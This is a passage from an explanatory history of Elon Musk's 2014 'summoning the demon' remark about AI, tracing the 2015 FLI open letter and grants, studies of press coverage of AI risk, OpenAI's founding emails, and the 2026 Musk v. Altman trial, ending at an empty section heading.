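A month later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark had co-founded, held a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Most of the programme covered economics, law and how to build human-level AI (FLI, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Musk spoke on the afternoon of Sunday 4 January, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is the runaway self-improvement he had described at the Vanity Fair conference. FLI kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's talk without permission. The programme links to slides from the session's other three speakers, including Bostrom, but not to any from Musk.

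FLI was planning this conference before Musk made the demon remark, so the remark did not cause it. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that FLI had planned it at least six months ahead, which means by early July 2014, more than three months before Musk's talk at MIT. About 70 researchers attended the conference.

Musk signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 11 January 2015, although its tone was very different from his. In the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories called the potential benefits of AI huge and mentioned an end to disease and poverty. They wanted research on how to get these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Their firmest statement was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The text does not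 contain the words "threat", "danger", "risk" or "superintelligence", or any request for regulation.

The letter's mild wording allowed people who disagreed with one another to sign. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, critics who thought the alarm was overdone, signed alongside Bostrom, Hawking and Russell. Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage was damaging the field. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and the total later passed 11,000. The signatures show wide support for safety research, but not how many signatories shared Musk's fear.

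*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), a 12-page document attached to the letter, came closer to what Musk had talked about. It divided the problems of making AI reliable into four kinds: verification (whether people built the system right), validity (whether they built the right system), security (how to keep attackers from manipulating it) and control (whether people can still fix a system they have built wrong). In Musk's analogy, the man with the pentagram fails to control the demon, whereas the document treated control as a research problem that might be solved. It raised the intelligence explosion only at the end, and according to the University of Georgia article, even that discussion was somewhat sceptical.

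Many reporters missed the difference in tone. A BBC headline said that experts had pledged to "rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for more research. Popular Science called this a falsehood and accused journalists of padding their stories with "endlessly recycled quotes from Musk and Hawking" instead of interviewing the people who had worked on the letter. The complaint suggests that Musk's warnings had become stock material for reporters less than three months after the MIT talk.

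### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). He had been warning about AI since the previous spring, though the statement makes him sound like a recent convert. The letter may well have determined when he gave the money and to whom, but it can't be the reason he cared. In a video about the gift he sounded more like he had at MIT, saying that human civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes.

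Headlines tended to present AI risk as a threat from robots. Examples from 2015 include the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* and socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies*. The socalTECH article also mentioned that Musk had likened AI to "summoning the demon" in October 2014.

FLI announced the first grants on 1 July. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to pay them about $7 million over up to three years. Musk's gift supplied $6 million. The other $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had read the applications and thought too many good ones would otherwise go unfunded.

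The extra money also made it easier for FLI to fund short projects. Musk had required FLI to pay out his $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would use money from the first year only, leaving part of the later years' budget unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such condition. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy judge the applications.

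Most of the grants were small. *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a news report hosted by the Oxford Martin School, lists the largest as $1.5 million for a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The other 36 projects received an average of about $158,000 each. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Three teams worked on systems that learn what people want by watching what they do, which is one way to avoid specifying a bad objective like the one in Musk's spam filter example. Manuela Veloso's team at Carnegie Mellon University tried to make AI systems explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, studied how a learning system could recognize a situation its designers hadn't anticipated and then act cautiously.

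Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at getting mainstream academics to work on AI safety. It also admitted that FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and that several applicants had considered dropping out because so much paperwork might bring so little money. This may be one reason few projects dealt with deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

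The grants were the most tangible result of Musk's worry about AI in these months. But they came from his money and contacts, and he could have made the same grants without making the remark.

At the end of January, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* quotes his answer. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he expected them to become "strong enough to be a concern." He wrote, "I agree with Elon Musk and some others on this," and said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

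Gates was the only prominent figure voicing concern about AI in these months who named Musk as someone he agreed with. He may have reached the same view independently, and like Musk, he had recommended Bostrom's book. He also considered the danger much less imminent than Musk had in a comment on Edge.org.

### Did the publicity help?

The people who organised the letter and the conference were unhappy with the coverage, though they mostly blamed the press and not Musk. Bart Selman of Cornell University, who contributed to the letter and spoke in the same session as Musk, told Popular Science that the letter was partly meant to calm the hysteria. He said the press went for the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over, when he was more worried about ordinary systems that meet their goals in ways nobody anticipated. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written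 almost entirely about superintelligence. That May, in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015), she was still complaining that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates.

If Selman was right about the letter's purpose, warnings like Musk's influenced it by creating an impression that its authors wanted to correct, rather than by persuading people. That would help explain why the letter is so bland.

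Tegmark made a similar complaint about films. The grants happened to coincide with the release of *Terminator Genisys*, and he said that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". But FLI did not avoid publicity. Its notice of the letter, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists coverage from 13 outlets, including the BBC and CNET, whose stories Popular Science had singled out as the worst.

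In February Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge centre that Musk advised, argued in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that all this was happening now because computers had suddenly improved at recognising images and speech and at driving cars. Effects on society that had seemed remote now seemed pressing. He mentioned Hawking but not Musk.

Musk had asked at MIT for regulators to step in, but his co-funder, Open Philanthropy, worried that more attention to the field might lead politicians to introduce "counterproductive regulation". On balance, it expected the research it was funding to make such regulation less likely.

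By the end of the year Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, could point to major growth in funding, research and discussion. They were defending themselves against ITIF, the think tank behind the Luddite Award. Musk had a part in both the funding and the mockery the field received in 2015. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, by then at Oxford, told The New York Times that people could now talk about the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". He was describing the debate as a whole and didn't credit the change to anyone.

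### A standard quotation

In a 2017 Vanity Fair article excerpted by ArtsJournal, Maureen Dowd traced Musk's fame as an AI pessimist to his appearance at MIT, where she said his views "first went viral". That is a slight exaggeration, because his earlier warnings had also made headlines, as CSER noted in 2014. Dowd quoted almost all of his MIT answer, including the part about regulation that many of the first reports had left out or made stronger.

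Musk himself kept restating the warning in new ways. In July 2017 he urged US governors to regulate AI before something went wrong, a firmer request than the one he had made at MIT. In Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, released in April 2018, he said that a human dictator will eventually die, but that a digital superintelligence could become "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape". He paid for people to stream the film free for a weekend, and CNBC and Newsweek both mentioned the immortal dictator in their headlines. Unlike the demon image, this one has no careless magician, and it describes an existential threat that people would survive.

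By January 2017, researchers knew Musk's opinions well enough to laugh when he contradicted them. The New York Times described a panel of nine at FLI's second big conference that month, where each speaker had to say whether superintelligence was possible. The speakers before Musk all said yes. He said "No," and the room laughed.

Writers who wanted a line from Musk about AI therefore had several to choose from.

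| When | Account | Subject | Words of Musk's that it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | BBC | Hawking's warning | "our biggest existential threat" |
| January 2015 | socalTECH | The gift to FLI | "summoning the demon" |
| January 2015 | Quartz | Gates's warning | The Spanish Inquisition, from CNBC |
| Early 2015 | University of Georgia | The past year in AI | The whole answer, and the Spanish Inquisition |
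| 2017 | ArtsJournal, from Vanity Fair | Musk's fears | Nearly the whole answer |
| June 2018 | The New York Times | The quarrel with Zuckerberg | "potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
| July 2026 | Afifi-Sabet | Quote of the day | "we are summoning the demon" |

Seven accounts are too few to prove anything, but the demon remark was clearly one line among several. The BBC and The New York Times both reported on the wider debate without mentioning it. Fast and Horvitz cited The Guardian's report of the MIT talk only as an example of people asking governments to regulate AI.

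The remark has lasted best as a standalone quotation. Manchester University put it on a page of teaching material, beside a picture from *Terminator 2*. On 30 July 2026, nearly 12 years after the talk, the technology site TechRadar made it the quote of the day. *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) introduced it by observing that many scientists and executives liken AI to a higher power, which made Musk's joke about an overconfident magician an example of religious language about AI.

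### What researchers have measured

Fast and Horvitz compiled the longest record of how the press discussed AI. They collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and picked out the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people to read each paragraph and record whether it was about AI, how optimistic it was, and whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears, including the fear that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

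This fear became much more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned it more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Coverage as a whole remained cheerful, however, with two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones throughout the 30 years. The amount of coverage began to climb steeply in late 2009, five years before Musk's talk. Fast and Horvitz were unsure why, but pointed to advances in deep learning and to the front-page story about the scientists' meeting. (Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that held the meeting.)

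The readers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as a mention if just one of its three readers had marked it. When they tested this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs turned out not to express it. Requiring two readers to agree would have removed these errors but lost 41% of the genuine cases. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were real. A long upward trend can still be visible with that much noise, but a jump in a single year might come from a handful of articles.

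Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 to see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper. Fear of losing control of AI rose there too. This makes it less likely that the trend merely reflected the newspaper editors' growing interest in the subject, although Reddit users may have picked up the fear from the news.

*The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020) analyzed Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 using a theory called the social amplification of risk. On this theory, public alarm depends on how people and institutions pass on news of a danger as well as on the harm it has done, so alarm can grow even when nothing has gone wrong. The study found that people on Twitter mostly associated the risk of AI with existential threats, and that this association became popular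 after the fourth quarter of 2014, the quarter in which Musk made his remark. It attributed the change to public statements by experts, since there had been no disaster to explain it.

The date fits Musk's remark very well, but it fits several other events nearly as well. His comment on Edge.org and Hawking's BBC interview came in the same quarter, and the open letter, the gift and Gates's statement followed in January.

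Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, reached a similar conclusion by tracing events between 2014 and 2018. He argued that prestigious people with questionable knowledge of AI had shaped the view of it as an existential threat. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he credited Hawking and Musk with popularizing doomsday scenarios and influencing policy discussion. A chronology like this can establish who spoke and when, but it is weaker evidence of what the public would have believed without their remarks.

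The opinion polls that Fast and Horvitz cite are from 2015 and 2016. The first, by the British Science Association, found that one person in three thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity, but without a poll that asked the same question before October 2014, nobody can say whether that was an increase. After the wave of alarming articles, the University of Georgia institute also polled its students, staff and former students, in a survey it called unscientific. Of the 70 or so who replied, 32% expected AI to threaten human existence at some point, but 93% thought it would be good for society overall. Nine of the 11 current and former faculty members rejected the idea that AI was an existential threat.

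Another problem with yearly newspaper counts is that more than four-fifths of 2014 had passed when Musk spoke at MIT. The 2014 figure therefore consists mostly of articles from before the remark, and the 2015 figure includes coverage of everything that happened in January. A daily count of articles about losing control of AI, excluding those that mention Musk, would better test whether he changed what reporters wrote about. It would still miss his effect on stories that quoted him, and it couldn't distinguish a reporter who took up the subject because of Musk from one who had just read Bostrom.

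## What part did the remark play in the founding of OpenAI?

The remark's effect on OpenAI is easier to test than its effect on public opinion, because many of the founders' emails are now public. Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024 over the company's turn from nonprofit to for-profit, and the case revealed much of the three men's correspondence from 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a forum compilation, reprints many of the messages. In them, Musk acts on the belief he had stated at MIT, but nobody mentions the demon or the talk.

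### Google, DeepMind and Larry Page

Musk wanted to keep advanced AI away from Google before he made the demon remark. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) says he learned at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He tried to stop the sale because he thought AGI would be especially dangerous in the hands of a giant private company. After Google bought DeepMind, he held a series of dinners to discuss how to counter Google and make AI safer. The *Complaint* doesn't date the dinners, so it is unclear whether any came before the MIT talk.

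In its formal answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) used the stock phrase that it lacked the knowledge to form a belief about these events, and denied them on that basis without offering a different version. That is reasonable for private dinners held before the company existed. If Musk's account is right, he had been worried about Google for about ten months when he spoke at MIT, and both the demon remark and OpenAI grew out of fears he already had.

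Musk himself gives more weight to a quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He testified in April 2026 that his concerns had crystallised at a meeting in 2015, when Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. He said Page then accused him of being a "specieist" (also spelled "speciesist"), someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told the jury OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Courthouse News described him as monotone for most of that day's testimony and most animated when he recounted his conversations with Page.

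This account rests on Musk's memory of a private conversation, which he described about eleven years later in a lawsuit he hoped to win. The *Complaint* had not mentioned Page in its account of the founding, which starts with the sale of DeepMind. The two explanations are compatible, since Page headed the company that had bought DeepMind, and if he saw nothing to fear in AI, that would have made the purchase look worse to Musk. But if the meeting took place in 2015, it cannot have prompted the demon remark, which Musk made in 2014.

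### Altman's proposal

Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a company that funds and advises start-ups, at the time. According to the *Complaint*, he approached Musk in early March 2015 for help with an open letter asking the US government to regulate AI for safety. OpenAI admits that the two men prepared a letter to the government about AI regulation. Their first documented work together on AI was therefore about regulatory oversight, which Musk had said at MIT he was increasingly inclined to support, though most people forgot that part of his answer. Altman may have gone to Musk because of Musk's public remarks, but by March Musk's gift to FLI for safety research was also public, so Altman had other ways to know Musk's views.

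It is unclear what became of the letter. Musk's lawyers first wrote that it came out on 28 October 2015, but three months later they left that statement out of the *First Amended Complaint* (2024). In June 2015 Altman wanted to delay the letter until the new laboratory was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off it.

Altman raised the idea of a laboratory in an email to Musk on the evening of 25 May. He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it was probably going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn what they might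 at a successful start-up. The project would also comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, and many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Altman was writing to Musk, who had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in a post, so the comparison was well chosen, whether or not Altman had that post in mind.

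On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would create "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

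In July Musk had dinner with Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher whom they later hired away from Google. According to OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit, they mostly discussed whether a new AGI project could catch up with DeepMind and stay competitive.

The planners also thought about safeguards. The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), describes an October email in which Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be heading the wrong way. In November Altman suggested a bylaw requiring the directors to approve the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". These rules could stop the staff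 from releasing a dangerous system, but they would not contain one that could escape, which is the kind of failure Musk had described at MIT.

### From fearing AI to building it

In his May email, Altman gave a reason why someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity would still start an AI company. He argued that nobody can prevent the technology, so refusing to build it only leaves the work to others. Some builders would handle it better than others, so people who care about the outcome should try to build it before Google does.

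Altman's case for building AI depended heavily on the claim that nobody could stop it, but he gave no argument for that claim in the email. He could reasonably have argued that several rich companies were already competing to hire researchers and that no government was trying to hold them back. But governments might have slowed the work or set conditions on it without stopping it altogether, and Altman was drafting a letter about regulation that same spring. He seems to have regarded regulation and a new laboratory as parts of one plan.

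The argument also depends on how a new competitor affects everyone else. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if Google builds AGI first and 10% if the new laboratory does, and the laboratory has a 25% chance of winning. Founding it would lower the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if the competition makes both sides hurry and adds three percentage points to each figure, the overall risk becomes 20.5%, slightly higher than without the laboratory. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Altman's conclusion doesn't follow just from believing that Google is the more dangerous builder. A founder would also have to believe that the new laboratory had a fair chance of winning and would not make its rivals much more reckless.

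In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk told his colleagues to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months to show that OpenAI was "for real". He wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

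Musk's story about the demon is a poor argument for Altman's plan, because if every summoner fails, it makes no difference whether Google or a nonprofit does the summoning. To accept Altman's reasoning, someone had to believe that good builders had at least some chance of controlling what they built. Musk presumably believed this, since he agreed to the plan, so "Doesn't work out" was probably never his full view.

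### "Action should follow belief"

The best evidence connecting Musk's MIT answer with OpenAI is an email he sent Altman in November 2015, which became Exhibit 12 at the trial. He probably wrote it around the 22nd, since he mentions a "great call" with Brockman, and Brockman wrote to him about a phone call that day. Musk said he would give the laboratory as much time as was useful, even if this did some harm to SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, then action should follow belief". He also said that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", which would surprise many people, and that he couldn't be lukewarm.

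This is nearly the claim he had made at MIT thirteen months earlier, when he guessed that the biggest existential threat was "probably" AI. Now he wrote "potentially" and added "near-term". He had given no date at MIT, but "near-term" fits the five to ten years in his comment on Edge.org. He did not mention the demon, and he proposed to do something about the threat himself, whereas at MIT he had suggested that regulators might do so.

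The email deserves more weight than his later testimony. He wrote it privately, years before the lawsuit, to a man who already wanted him involved, and he was about to spend time and money acting on the belief. On 22 November he also told Brockman that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. These messages make it hard to believe that Musk talked about existential threats only for show.

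They are weaker evidence about the remark. Musk may have felt obliged to act after telling an audience that AI was probably the greatest danger to humanity, and the email's wording fits that explanation. But he wrote about what he believed, not about what he had said in public. He held that belief before the MIT talk, and it could have led him to OpenAI even if nobody there had asked him about AI.

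In the same email, Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", to suggest digital intelligence available to everyone, the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The phrase comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where one ring gives the Dark Lord power over the wearers of the others. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The demon story is about losing control of AI, but Musk also worried that DeepMind might keep control of its AI and use it to rule everyone else.

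OpenAI's founders planned to meet this second danger by spreading the technology widely. Brockman explained the reasoning in March 2016, in a draft reply to a Wired fact-checker, and Musk approved the draft. If many agents had roughly the same capability, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This might work against a would-be tyrant, but it is much less reassuring if owners can't control their machines, because more owners means more chances for one to lose control.

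A correspondent whose name is blacked out raised a similar objection with Musk on 2 January 2016. The correspondent wrote that publishing everything would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make the world less safe, and linked to a Slate Star Codex post about whether AI should be open. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that the blogger was worried about a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in an AI system's abilities. If that happened, and if a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, he argued, openness would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe one. Sutskever proposed becoming less open as the company came closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should share in the benefits but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

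Sutskever's answer covers an unscrupulous builder but not a well-meaning one who makes a mistake. Musk alluded to that second possibility in April, when he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. He described the aim as "developing safe AGI", then added in brackets that he hoped they were not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". Of Musk's lines on The Verge's list, this is the closest to his joke about the demon, and the one in which he most plainly admits that OpenAI might turn out to be like the man with the holy water.

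That same month, an assistant to Maureen Dowd, the columnist who later wrote about Musk for Vanity Fair, gave him a chance to repeat the MIT remark. The assistant asked for his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical". Musk replied that powerful technologies are double-edged, and gave the example of a Microsoft chatbot that had quickly "turn[ed] incredibly negative". Microsoft had shut it down 16 hours after launch because it was posting offensive messages. Musk wrote that the wise course was to be cautious and make sure that no one company or person controlled AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

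### The launch

Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI in a blog post on 11 December 2015. They described it as a nonprofit research company that would develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Musk and Altman were co-chairs. Donors including both men and the investor Peter Thiel had pledged $1 billion, though the company expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

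In the post's one direct statement about danger, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the possible benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom, and so was the harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly". "Built" covers Musk's worry about control, and "used" covers misuse. The post doesn't mention a demon or an existential threat, so a reader who knew Musk only as a co-chair would not have learned from it that he thought AI might end the human race.

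The emails suggest why. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman on 8 December, in an email with a draft of the opening. Brockman had said in November that the message mainly had to appeal to researchers, and many of them disliked alarming talk about AI. The announcement listed Yoshua Bengio, who had complained about such talk earlier in 2015, as an adviser. Musk had wanted a version that also appealed to the general public, so that people would root for the company, but his draft didn't mention an existential threat. His main worry in it was that the power of digital intelligence might become "overly concentrated".

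The published text also circulated in slightly different forms. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on FLI's website on the day of the launch. In that version, the founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The post now on OpenAI's website ends the phrase at "as possible". It is uncertain whether someone removed "safely" later or the two texts differed from the start, but the word was an important qualification for a company that planned to give its research away.

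Privately, the founders were thinking about DeepMind. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that it was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. The recruits had accepted salaries of $175,000, and OpenAI added $100,000 to each the next day. On the afternoon of the launch, Musk congratulated the new staff and told them that "organizations you know well" outgunned them by a ridiculous margin, but that they had right on their side.

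### Two accounts for the court

Musk's lawyers described OpenAI's founding in August 2024 and again in November. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) changed little apart from three of the legal claims. In the August version, they wrote that Musk had "repeatedly warned" that advanced AI was "likely the greatest existential threat we face today", which is close to what he said at MIT just before his suggestion about regulators. They also mentioned his calls for regulation. Their account of the founding did not quote the "summoning the demon" remark, perhaps because they thought a joke about holy water would not help a judge take his concern seriously.

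They described the dangers in plainer terms than Musk had used on stage, saying that AI might replace the whole human workforce, spread disinformation, impersonate people, manipulate political and military systems, and eventually lead to human extinction. They credited Stephen Hawking and Bill Joy, whom they named as leading figures, with worrying about AI before Musk did. In the November version they replaced Joy with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just won a Nobel Prize.

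Musk's fear of AI is important to his lawyers' argument. They alleged that Altman "feigned altruism" and presented himself as sharing Musk's "well-known concerns" in order to get free start-up capital and help with recruiting. If this is true, the demon remark mattered to OpenAI because it was the most famous of the public warnings that showed Altman how to win Musk over. But the allegation is about Altman's state of mind, and nobody has produced an email in which he plans to deceive Musk. His proposals about safety and regulation are consistent with either sincerity or flattery.

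OpenAI denied the allegation. It gave the same answer to the paragraph about Musk's long-standing fears as it had about the dinners, that it lacked the knowledge to form a belief. Taken literally, that is an odd reply, since Musk's warnings were among the most widely reported in the history of AI. But lawyers use the formula freely, and the paragraph also covered Musk's private concerns, which OpenAI's lawyers had no way to check.

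According to OpenAI, the company began with an idea that Altman had discussed with Brockman and proposed to Musk in May 2015. In this account, Altman and Brockman understood that AGI could transform science and the economy but that "the technology presented risks". Musk "expressed support" but became more involved only in November, after meeting the people the others had recruited. His years of warnings have no part in the account. Musk's lawyers say Altman brought in Brockman after Musk had agreed to the June plan. The emails in the forum compilation don't show when Brockman joined, because he first appears in them in November.

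| Account | What set things going | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, December 2015 | Rapid progress in deep learning | AI "built or used incorrectly" |
| Musk's email about Zuckerberg, April 2016 | The risks of any powerful technology | Control by one company or person |
| Musk's *Complaint*, August 2024 | Google's purchase of DeepMind | "Likely the greatest existential threat" |
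| OpenAI's answer, April 2025 | An idea of Altman and Brockman's | Unspecified "risks" |
| Musk's testimony, April 2026 | Page calling him a "specieist" | Google not taking the risks seriously |

None of these five accounts mentions the MIT talk. They differ in ways that suited the people giving them. A company trying to hire researchers had reason to start its account with deep learning, and a defendant whom Musk accused of exploiting his fears had reason to leave them out. Musk gave a different reason for founding OpenAI each time, but all three involve Google or the concentration of power.

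The two sides also disagree about how important Musk was to OpenAI. His lawyers wrote that he gave more than $44 million by September 2020, recruited Sutskever and other scientists, and lent the venture his name. Without him, they wrote, "there would have been no OpenAI". OpenAI admits that he helped with recruiting and made funding commitments, but denies that he was the driving force and disputes whether the money counts as his own direct donation. Musk's promise to cover the rest of the $1 billion, and the trouble the founders took to keep him, suggest that he mattered a great deal. But even if OpenAI would not exist without him, that would be because of his money, contacts and conviction, all of which he would have had without the demon remark.

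### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland on Monday 27 April 2026, and Musk took the stand the next day. He began with his views on the risks of AI and the story about Page, which Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called "oft-told". He said that he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", and that his brother had called it "a buzzkill". He argued that the people who build AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", almost the same phrase he had used in his draft of the launch announcement ten years earlier.

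Musk also testified that he met with President Obama in 2015. "I really just wanted to warn him about AI," he said. His lawyers had earlier written only that he "reached out to" the president that year and that regulation never came. OpenAI had pleaded no knowledge of any contact. A meeting would fit the call for oversight Musk made at MIT and the letter he was preparing with Altman, but his testimony is weak evidence of what was said there.

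OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk was suing out of "sour grapes" because he had lost a power struggle and OpenAI had succeeded without him. Savitt spoke of "a tale of two Elons", arguing that Musk had known early on that the company might set up a for-profit arm. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reported that Savitt questioned Musk about emails he had written before the founding on whether OpenAI should be an ordinary company. In one, dated 20 November 2015, Musk wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning a normal business corporation with a charity alongside it. Within days, in the email about action following belief, he was proposing an independent charity, though he didn't explain the change in the emails.

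Altman testified in May that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed for either a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman also said Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Some of the documents support Altman's claim that Musk wanted control. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly.

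Brockman and Sutskever answered Musk that month with the argument he had used against Google. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They wrote that they feared one too, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. They also doubted Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk told them he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to the nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018.

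Musk could have wanted control and still been sincere in his fear of AI. Someone who believed that AI might destroy humanity, and who trusted his own judgement more than other people's, might want control for that very reason. Altman's wish to run the company is also compatible with real concern about safety. The jury would have had to look beyond what the emails said to decide whether either man's stated motive was real.

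The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, as reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), though she added that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. The jurors had already heard Musk describe his fears, but they had to consider what the founders had promised one another and whether Musk had sued in time, not whether he was right about AI.

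On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for his claims, had passed. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict and said that substantial evidence supported it. The court therefore never ruled on whether Altman had feigned concern about AI or whether the founders had broken a promise to Musk.

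Musk treated the result as a technicality. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by "stealing a charity". The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the verdict set a precedent for looting charities. He would presumably have to overturn the finding about the deadline before any jury could consider whether Altman had shared his fear of AI or only pretended to.

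## How does the remark fit with Musk's own building of AI?

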